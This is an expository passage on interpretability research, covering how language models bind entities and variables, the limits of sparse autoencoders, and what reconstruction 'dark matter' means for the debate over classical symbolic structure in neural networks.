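- The positional mechanism works out that pie is in the second group, then retrieves the person in the second group.
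- The lexical mechanism retrieves the person who is bound to "pie".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to Ann herself, which the model has already found by means of "pie".

The reflexive mechanism is useful even though it sounds redundant, because information in these models flows only from left to right. "Pie" comes after "Ann", so the vector at Ann's position cannot contain information about pie.

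Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the model a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asked what Tim loves. In a second run, the list said that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and they asked what Ann loves. They then copied the activation at the last position of the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. If the copied information is "second group", the answer should change from tea to jam. If it is "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should change to ale, and if it is a pointer to pie, to pie.

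With twenty groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers from a small model in Google's Gemma family, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more exact. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

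Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the behaviour in a formula that gives each group a score. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of a single group, while the positional mechanism adds a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. Using only an exact positional pointer gave 0.44, which is worse than treating all the groups as equally likely. Using all three mechanisms but replacing the bell curve with an exact pointer gave about 0.85. These figures compare probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of groups, so the formula may predict individual answers less well.

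The difference between 0.85 and 0.95 bears on Smolensky's claim that symbols describe a network only approximately. Three exact pointers are a symbolic description, and they account for most of the model's behaviour. The rest depends on distance, because the model confuses a group with its neighbours more than with distant groups. Such errors would favour Smolensky over a classical account, but here they appeared when an intervention had made the mechanisms conflict. Feng and Steinhardt had similarly found that a model could no longer tell two pairs apart when their identifiers were too close together.

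### Learning to follow variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to see how binding develops during training. Its task was to give the value of one variable in a short program made of lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". For z, it had to go from z to q, then to b, then to 8, while ignoring other chains in the same program. The chains had one to four steps. The same letter could occur in two roles, as the name of a variable on one line and the value of another variable on the next.

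The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to pick numbers from the first two lines, where the answers to long chains often were. Much later its accuracy rose above 99%, and the finished network answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

To find out how, Wu and colleagues ran each program again with a different number at the start of the chain, and copied activations from this run into the original. This changed the answer when they copied activations at the right-hand side of each line in the chain, at a later layer for each successive line. The number was moving from "b = 8" to "q = b" to "z = q" and then to the question. A few attention heads moved most of this information, and one of them was involved in both the second and third steps, as we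 would expect if the network reuses a general operation. Wu and colleagues compare the residual stream to a computer's addressable memory, where a program can store a value under a name and look it up later.

However, the network still used its old shortcut. When the answer to a longer chain was on the first line, the network often sent it straight to the end at an early layer without following the chain. For four-step chains, the researchers could trace the steps only partway. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, so the high accuracy does not show that the network could follow a chain of ten steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to finish, whereas a computer running a general procedure could continue until it ran out of memory.

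### Classical, nonclassical or approximate?

One could read these results as showing that trained networks implement a classical system. The variable-binding network comes closest, since it stores values under arbitrary names and tracks them from line to line. On this reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma still stands, and the network is just the machinery that runs a symbolic program.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who worked on the variable-binding study, thinks the choice between a classical architecture and no structure at all is a false dilemma. In a talk at the Australian National University, he argues that transformers apply the same operations to different items and that their representations have constituents, but are vectors rather than discrete symbols. Attention combines these representations by what he calls "fuzzy variable binding". If he is right, networks can be systematic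 without being classical, and interpretability researchers can explain their behaviour in terms of structured representations without assuming Fodor's language of thought.

How far the positional signal spreads, and how it combines with the other two signals, affects which item a language model retrieves. This favours Millière's reading over implementation for large language models. A classical theorist could reply that every physical computer is fuzzy if we look closely enough, and that a VAX with slightly noisy circuits is still a VAX. That reply is fair as long as the noise doesn't affect how the machine handles its symbols, but in the language models it does. Still, the success of the three exact pointers suggests that a classical description would often be good enough.

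It is harder to choose between his reading and a more deflationary one, on which networks only approximate structure for familiar kinds of input. Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic behaviour, which means handling new combinations correctly, from systematic representations, which are built from the same parts in different arrangements. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most tests measure behaviour, which can make representations seem more or less systematic than they are. One transformer that learned to give directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn very well, but it had learned streets that did not exist, and its routes often failed when it had to make a detour. Conversely, some models that did badly on a test of sentence meaning improved greatly when researchers changed the format of the answers without changing their meaning.

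The binding studies avoid part of this problem because they intervene on representations, but they mostly lack a demanding enough test of behaviour. Vegner and colleagues recommend a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words when each word is in a position it occupied in training. It is strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside embedded clauses. Researchers cannot easily test a pretrained language model for the strong form, because they usually do not know which positions a word occupied in the training data.

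Researchers could test this by training a model on text in which certain nouns never appear as objects. They would then check whether the model correctly interprets sentences that use those nouns as objects, and whether it binds them with the same vectors it uses for other nouns. If it passed both tests, the deflationary reading would be hard to maintain. If it failed, it would have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of someone who had learned English from a phrase book.

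## Do sparse autoencoders find the network's own units?

A classical system has a fixed stock of symbols that recur across expressions, and the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems a natural candidate for such a stock. Bricken and colleagues thought there might be a basic set of meaningful directions from which a network builds more complex ones. But they left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method, partly because a stronger one might recover features that the network could not access.

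In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that the network's own units would have to be unique (the set has no variants), complete (it omits no feature) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller ones). They call such a set canonical. Experiments have tested SAEs on all three properties.

### Six latents or nine

The critic of the strong feature hypothesis warned that a network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, while a large dictionary learned nine latents, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty explains why. If the six directions are at right angles, a blue square activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each in a six-latent dictionary, for a total of 2. A nine-latent dictionary can use a single latent that points halfway between those two directions, at a strength of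 about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, and inactive latents add nothing to the penalty, so training will favour the nine-latent dictionary if there is room for it.

The two dictionaries differ on combinations missing from the training data. Suppose the data contains no green triangles. The six colour and shape latents can still represent one, but the eight latents for the other combinations cannot. Each of the eight would add an unwanted colour or shape, and the others can't cancel it because a latent's activity is never negative. Like Evans's speaker who learned a hundred sentences as separate facts, the dictionary of combinations can't handle a new one, even though the network it describes represents colour and shape separately.

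In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In one of Bricken and colleagues' examples, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. To find out what the extra latents in large dictionaries do, Leask and colleagues inserted them into smaller dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. An added latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse repeated information the smaller dictionary already had.

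There were too many combinations to test, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by cosine similarity, the dot product of two unit-length directions. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This threshold is a rough guide, since a latent that combined three old features equally would have a similarity of only 0.58 to each. But latents below the threshold tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, had already reported that a larger dictionary contained latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

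Other latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE on the larger dictionary's own directions, to see whether they divided further. It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Since an SAE always returns some decomposition, this alone is weak evidence that the Einstein latent is a compound. The evidence is stronger because the pieces resembled latents in smaller dictionaries, which were learned from the network's activations rather than from the larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to reach a canonical set of units, and they are unsure whether such a set exists.

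### Feature absorption

Splitting can be harmless. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has two latents for words beginning with L instead of one, the first for capital L and the second for lowercase, and a researcher can easily use both. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a worse kind, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role.

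"A is for Absorption" studied first letters because the correct answer is always known. The prompts gave the model a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word to complete. Chanin et al. trained linear probes to read the first letter from the activation vector at that word, and compared each probe with the sparse autoencoder latent that best matched it. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as the probes did.

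One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of its detections are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. Yet it did not activate on the word "short", which the model can spell. A different latent, for variants of "short", activated instead. That latent's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues removed its S component and ablated only what was left, the effect almost disappeared.

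The sparsity penalty also causes absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" is present in 25% of inputs, and "short" in 5%, always together with "starts with S". With one latent for each feature, the total activity is 1 on the 20% of inputs that have only the first feature and 2 on the 5% that have both, for an average of 0.30. If the "short" latent includes the S direction and the S latent does not activate on "short", the total on those inputs falls from 2 to 1.41, and the average falls to 0.27. The reconstruction is still exact. Chanin and colleagues proved that for such a pair the penalty keeps falling as absorption increases. They also trained a small SAE on four artificial features, and it recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the latent for the other feature failed to activate on inputs that contained both, even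 though every feature was linear and sparse.

To measure how often this happens, they counted a word as absorbed if the probe got its first letter right, every main latent for that letter was inactive, and one other latent pointed partly in the letter's direction and had a clearly larger effect than any other when ablated. They then divided the number of absorbed words by the number the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and the rate was higher in larger or sparser dictionaries. It also varied a great deal from letter to letter. These rates are probably underestimates, because the count leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents absorb the letter together.

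### Changing the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so training twice on the same data and comparing the dictionaries is a simple test of whether the result is unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity. They did this once with the directions that detect each latent and once with the directions each latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a pair as shared only if both methods produced it with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small research model, had about 32,000 latents each and shared 42% of them, while the two for Meta's Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 each and shared 30%.

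Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The closest latent in the other dictionary was essentially unrelated to it. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find.

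Agreement between dictionaries depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. The older type, which uses a ReLU and a penalty on total activity, was more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred in smaller dictionaries of that type. So the 30% figure applies to one method on one model and is not a general limit on agreement between dictionaries.

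Sparse autoencoders could still be finding fixed units if each run picks a different sample from a much larger stock. If every feature were equally likely to be picked, a 30% overlap between dictionaries of 131,000 latents would imply a stock of about 440,000, and doubling the size of the dictionaries should double the percentage overlap. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. This could be because small dictionaries find the common features and large ones add rare features, on which different runs rarely agree. That explanation fits the finding that the most frequently active latents tended to recur in all the other runs and the least frequently active in none of them, although many unmatched latents were also active often.

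A better test is to add more runs, because if the network has a finite stock of units, new runs should eventually stop finding new ones. After nine runs, about 35% of latents still occurred in only one dictionary. The share was falling slowly, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the data much better than one that fell towards zero. This counts against a fixed stock, though nine runs are not many to extrapolate from. The matching rule may also understate how much the dictionaries agree. A latent for blue squares and one for blue circles have a similarity of only 0.5 although both contain blue, so two dictionaries could combine the same features in different ways and appear to have little in common.

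### Are latents parts of a word's meaning?

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, its entries might not be units of meaning. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) considers the view that a language model represents a word's meaning as a combination of features, so that "king" might combine masculine, royal, leader and head of family. One argument for this view is that an SAE rebuilds an activation vector by adding latents together, so the latents must be the vector's parts.

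In reply, Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns of equal width. Many columns will be duplicates, and the same column can help rebuild many different words. But a column is a product of the font and the cutting, and we can learn nothing from it about what the words mean. Similarly, a set of latents can rebuild an activation vector without being parts of what the vector represents.

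This succeeds against the argument from reconstruction, but latents have two advantages over strips of paper. First, many latents are interpretable, which Grindrod accepts as some evidence for the view. How strong that evidence is depends on how interpretable a dictionary for an untrained network would look. Second, changing a latent's activity can have predictable effects. Templeton and colleagues made Claude keep talking about the Golden Gate Bridge by increasing the activity of one latent.

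Grindrod also raises Fodor's residuum problem, an old objection to the idea that words have definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, then removing "coloured" should leave a meaning. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours already seems to be a colour, so the remainder isn't a possible meaning by itself. Grindrod thinks the problem is worse for latents because they come in degrees, and it is hard to say what "king" would mean with half as much "royal". A latent for Einstein raises a similar difficulty, since "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" fit Max Planck just as well, and something else has to make it a latent for Einstein.

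The problem is less serious for a network than for a theory of definitions, because only the vectors the network uses have to mean something, not every vector it could produce. Some subtractions also leave a meaningful remainder. Chanin and colleagues subtracted "starts with S" from the latent for "short", and the idea of the word without its spelling makes sense.

Grindrod then examines a sample of 25 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each. Their labels included references to salt, roofing materials, air conditioning systems, a programming keyword, and pilots' credentials. These look too specific to be the building blocks of other meanings. Larger dictionaries are no more promising. Those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* have up to 34 million latents, far more than there are words to build from them, and he argues that nothing forces an SAE of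 that size to find basic meanings.

Twenty-five labels are a small sample, and a language model wrote each one from texts that activate the latent. Grindrod found a misleading label when he examined the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. The label for one active latent mentioned physical effort, but the latent responded most strongly to verbs about parts of the body, such as "his knees flexed". The latent for "grow" was the most active on that word and carried most of its core meaning, which left little for the other latents to add.

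Grindrod's conclusion threatens classical structure less than it may seem to. Fodor thought that sentences have parts, but for much of his career he denied that the meanings of most words do. He and Pylyshyn had refused to count "has a handle" as a constituent of "cup" for much the same reason. A dictionary with an indivisible entry for salt and another for air conditioning is roughly the vocabulary Fodor would have expected, and Grindrod notes the resemblance to Fodor's atomism. Grindrod himself prefers holism, the view that words mean what they do because of their relations to other words, and would add latents to that web of relations. Holism is also compatible with a word making the same contribution to every sentence, because it concerns what gives a word its meaning and leaves open whether that meaning changes between sentences.

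### Nested dictionaries and practical uses

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption and unwanted combinations, a different training objective might prevent them. Grindrod describes one attempt, the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues (2025). It divides the latents into groups and is trained to reconstruct the activation vector from the first group alone, then from the first two, and so on. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one. If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", the first group no longer captures even the first letter, so the training objective penalizes absorption. In the example with directions at right angles, the first group's squared error doubles from 1 to 2.

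Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption and the combining of features, but it is doubtful that they find basic meanings. In Grindrod's sample of 25, the group meant to be most general included forms of the verb "to be", but also error handling in a specialised kind of software. A latent for the word "the" was in the most specific group. The method also imposes a nested order on the latents, so finding that order afterwards is weak evidence that the network has it.

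Another reply is that splitting reflects real hierarchies among concepts. Algebra is a kind of mathematics and a greyhound is a kind of dog, so dictionaries of different sizes could each be accurate at their own level of detail. This is plausible for capital and lowercase L. It doesn't explain why "short" is an exception to "starts with S", and it needs adjusting for "blue square", which belongs under both "blue" and "square" and so has no single place in a tree. Still, a network could have one correct hierarchy of features without having one correct list. Paulo and Belrose also lean towards a hierarchical picture, but they describe it as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories.

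Like Leask and colleagues, they recommend judging dictionaries by their usefulness. A researcher can try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. This advice is sensible for exploring a model or steering its output, but riskier when a missed case matters. If a latent for deception had the same kind of gap as the latent for S, a monitor that relied on it would miss some deceptive answers without warning.

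### Do the parts stay the same in every context?

Latents do not behave like context-independent parts. An active latent always adds the same direction to the reconstruction, but how strongly it activates can depend on what else is present. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a version of their artificial example in which the strength of the general feature varied slightly. When that feature occurred alone at strength 1, its latent's activation was also 1. When the specific feature was present too, the latent's activation was only 0.22, although the general feature's strength was still 1. If the general feature weakened to 0.75 while the specific feature was present, its latent did not activate.

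Something similar seems to happen in Gemma. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model reported by switching off the latent for the right letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best dictionaries, this worked well on average in some layers, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. A latent that represents S in most words but has no effect in the rest would be a poor symbol for that letter.

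None of this shows that the network's own parts vary with context. In the artificial example, the experimenters had built the parts to be constant, and the SAE introduced the variation. In Gemma, when the S latent did not activate on "short", the S direction was still present in the activation vector and still affected the answer. On that evidence, the network represents first letters more consistently than the dictionary does. But first letters are unusual in having a correct answer for every word. For most of what a language model represents, nobody has a list of correct answers, so it is much harder to tell whether an inconsistent latent reflects the network or the dictionary.

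## What is in the activity that features leave unexplained?

An SAE almost never reconstructs an activation vector exactly, and researchers call the difference between the original and the reconstruction "dark matter." It might consist of features that no dictionary has found yet, information in a format that a list of directions cannot capture, or the SAE's own errors. Only information in another format would count against the strong linear representation hypothesis.

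### Measuring dark matter

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than using x̄ every time.

Another measure is the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and see how much its loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

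1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

"Loss with zeros" means the loss when every number in the activation vector is set to zero. This usually wrecks the model, so the comparison makes the SAE look better. Suppose the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12, and the loss with the SAE is 2.5. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but the 0.5 rise means the probability of the right token has typically fallen by about 40%.

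An SAE can have a small FVU and still seriously damage the model's predictions, because FVU weights each direction by how much the activity varies along it, not by how much the model uses it. Suppose a layer has two units. The first has a variance of 99. The second is 1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, equally often, so its variance is 1. An SAE that rebuilds the first unit perfectly but always gives 0 for the second has an FVU of only 1%. If later layers rely on the second unit to choose between "is" and "are", the model can only guess when it runs on the reconstruction, and its loss on that word rises from about 0 to ln 2, or 0.69.

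Something similar can happen in language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split concept vectors into two parts. They built one part from directions chosen for their effect on which words the model produces. This part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Shi and colleagues know of no replication.

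FVU is even more misleading if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few units at a few positions in the text. They help attention heads that have nothing useful to attend to, and they can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this flatters SAEs. If a direction has a share *w* of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

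FVU ≈ (1 − *w*) × FVU of everything else

For a middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction. For Google's Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries released by another group, the typical fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction was about twice the total FVU. For the older Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, also released by other groups, it was only 2% to 5% higher than the total.

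Transcoders need a different measure because they approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activity. In an 18-layer model that Shi and colleagues discuss, a transcoder with 10 million latents accounted for 61% of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength. The rest passed through error nodes, which represent what the transcoder missed. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total size, accounted for 37%. Part of the improvement may have come from shorter paths, which have fewer chances to pass through an error node. These percentages measure paths, so they can't be converted into an FVU.

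### Would a larger dictionary be enough?

If dark matter consisted only of undiscovered features, a large enough dictionary should eventually remove it. OpenAI researchers expected that a faithful description of a model like GPT-4 would need a very large number of features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) presents their study of how the error changes as dictionaries grow. They found that it falls along a power law towards a constant above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary of *n* latents, their fitted curve is

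FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^−0.317

This gives an FVU of 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. Making the dictionary 64 times larger removes less than a third of the unexplained variance, and an infinitely large one would still have an FVU of 18.6%.

The constant for an infinitely large dictionary is extrapolated from the sizes that researchers have tried, and Shi and colleagues stress that it isn't a proven minimum. It also doesn't follow from the interference between features in superposition, because the known limits on interference apply to linear readings of features and an SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

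The OpenAI researchers suggested that the constant might come from a part of the activity with no sparse structure. For comparison, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian noise. Leaving aside any constant, doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on activity from GPT-2 Small. A noise-like component would therefore add a nearly constant error, but a dense code that the network uses might do the same.

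### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by measuring how much of the error a linear function of the original activation could predict. Suppose a network has three features at right angles, and the SAE has learned only the first two. For the activation (2, 1, 3), the error is (0, 0, 3). A matrix that keeps the third number and replaces the others with zero predicts the error perfectly for this and every other activation. Now suppose the SAE has learned a feature but outputs zero for it whenever its strength is below 1. The error then equals the feature's strength below 1 and drops to zero above it, which no linear function can match.

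They fitted their predictions to 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on about 97,000 others, using SAEs for two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. These figures average over the coordinates, so they are not exactly shares of the total error. Another linear function predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The tokens with large errors were mostly the same for larger and smaller SAEs.

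In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear function could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. Engels and colleagues therefore divided dark matter into three parts:

- **Absent features** are the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows.
- **Linear error** is the rest of what a linear function can predict. On their extrapolation, some of it would remain even in a very large dictionary.
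- **Nonlinear error** is what a linear function cannot predict.

Nonlinear error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than linearly predictable error. A new SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on linearly predictable error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Nonlinear error also mattered to the model's predictions, since adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction recovered loss roughly in proportion to the size of that error.

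Engels and colleagues tested the division by treating an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimates closely followed the amounts added. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions, so its success depends on real activations having a structure similar to an SAE's dictionary.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear part by replacing the SAE's one-step encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best latents in the same dictionary. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE reconstructions from the preceding layer and from the attention and MLP layers that feed layer 20 worked better, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is calculated partly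 from that reconstruction.

### Rare features and faulty dictionaries

There is good evidence that undiscovered features make up some of the dark matter. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, point out that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, although a dictionary of 34 million latents contained features for only about 60% of them. They argued that a dictionary trained on all kinds of text uses up its latents on common patterns, so they trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models using only medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers.

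On medical text, the medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less. The remaining error was smaller but more nonlinear. We would expect this if the medical SAEs had found features that the general ones lacked, since missing features mostly produce linear error. Part of the advantage may come from the text's narrow format, because about 183,000 of the examples were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain needs. This is hard to establish because the remaining nonlinear error could include features that aren't directions.

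SAEs also make errors that have nothing to do with the network's format. For example, Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, though Engels and colleagues found that this accounts for only part of the linear error. Massive activations cause a larger problem. In three models Delisle and Tan examined, the SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild the dominant direction at the affected tokens, which left almost none for the rest of the activity. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in everything else fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for most other models.

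This also explains part of the disagreement between dictionaries trained from different random weights. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second dictionary, because different runs had rebuilt the dominant direction from different pieces. Once this direction was removed, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents had a match in the affected models, but agreement across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

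Gradient pursuit suggests that the encoder does not cause most nonlinear error. However, it searches within a fixed dictionary and can use no more latents than the encoder did, so it will not help much if the directions are wrong or the limit is too strict. Nonlinear error did fall when more latents could be active, which suggests that the limit causes some of it.

### Dense codes, curves and noise

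A feature that is active on most inputs uses up part of an SAE's sparsity budget each time, so training may leave it out. Researchers often suspected that latents which activate very frequently, called dense latents, were accidents of training, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) found that many have a function. Some track position in the text, and others regulate how confident the model's predictions are. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions these latents used and trained a new SAE on what was left, few new dense latents appeared. If the latents were only accidents of training, they should have come back. This is good evidence that the network uses some dense codes, but SAEs did find these ones, so the result doesn't tell us how much of the remaining dark matter is dense.

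An SAE can approximate a curved feature, such as a circle for the days of the week, with many latents that each respond to one stretch of the curve. More latents give a closer fit, so curvature could explain why the error falls slowly as the dictionary grows, but it doesn't by itself explain a constant error in very large dictionaries.

The remaining activity could also be noise. A network normally gives the same activation for the same input, so "noise" here means variation that has no use or pattern. The finding that nonlinear error affects the model's predictions is weaker evidence against harmless noise than it seems. If the error consists of the SAE's mistakes, adding it back corrects them, so the predictions would improve even if the error contained no further information.

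### Storing a sequence like an onion

We can more easily judge what a list of directions can miss when we know how a network stores something. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of thirty, and then repeat it. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose gates control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. All the information about the sequence had to pass through a single hidden state.

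The smallest networks stored each symbol in the same direction wherever it occurred, and recorded its position by its size. Suppose that the hidden state has two units, and the symbols are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). The network adds the first symbol at full size, the second at a tenth of that, and the third at a hundredth. The sequence B, A, C becomes

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.09, 1)

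The sequence A, B, C becomes (0.99, 0.1) and B, A, C becomes (0.09, 1), so the state records the order. To read (0.09, 1), the network finds the nearest symbol, B, and subtracts it. The remainder, (0.09, 0), is closest to a tenth of A, and subtracting a tenth of A leaves (−0.01, 0), a hundredth of C. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. No direction isolates the third symbol, because any direction that responds to a symbol in third place responds more strongly to the same symbol in first or second place.

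They tested this account by changing one stored symbol and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. For the linear accounts, they searched for a separate set of directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and replaced the activity along those directions with activity from another run. For the onion account, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both at the scale for that position. The table gives the percentage of successful changes.

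| Units in hidden state | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The networks with 48 and 64 units repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they had stored the symbols somehow, but the linear changes almost never worked. When Csordás and colleagues held the main scaling terms in the onion method fixed, its success in the networks with 64 units fell from 87% to 21%. The onion method also worked on the largest networks, even though these had separate directions for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one also includes the failure of the linear methods.

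This result refutes the claim that neural networks always represent features as directions, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. Larger networks tended to use directions. An onion code is also only good for reading a sequence in order, while a language model often has to retrieve one item from the middle of a text. Csordás and colleagues suggest that language models might still face pressure to use such codes because they store many features in relatively few dimensions, but they did not test this.

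### What dark matter would mean for classical structure

The onion code violates the strong linear representation hypothesis, yet it has more classical structure than a plain sum of features. A symbol has the same direction in every position, any symbol can take any position, and the output depends on the symbols' order. In effect, the code is a tensor product in which each role is a number instead of a vector. Because the roles are multiples of one another, no linear operation can unbind the symbols, and the network has to remove them one at a time. Fodor and McLaughlin would still object that the state (0.09, 1) doesn't contain an A.

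In the same example, an SAE with latents for A and B would rebuild (0.09, 1) perfectly, as B plus 0.09 times A. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would be zero, but its description would omit C and the positions of all three symbols. So a small residue doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has captured a network's structure. It isn't evidence of classical structure either, since a network with an indivisible node for every sentence could leave none.

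A large residue is just as hard to interpret. If it consists of rare features, researchers need to add more features to their list, and they will still have to find out whether the network has rules for combining them. If it consists of the SAE's mistakes, it is not evidence about the network. If it is noise, it would matter to a classical theorist only if it changed how the network handled its symbols.

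A classical system could use dense or curved codes, though they appear to fit the classical view less well. An ordinary computer is a symbolic machine, and it uses a dense code for letters. A curve suits a continuous quantity, such as time or temperature, better than a set of separate symbols, but a classical system could treat a point on the curve as the value of a variable. The unexplained activity might also include relations that a search for features misses, such as who is chasing whom. Finding such relations would be the most important discovery for this question.

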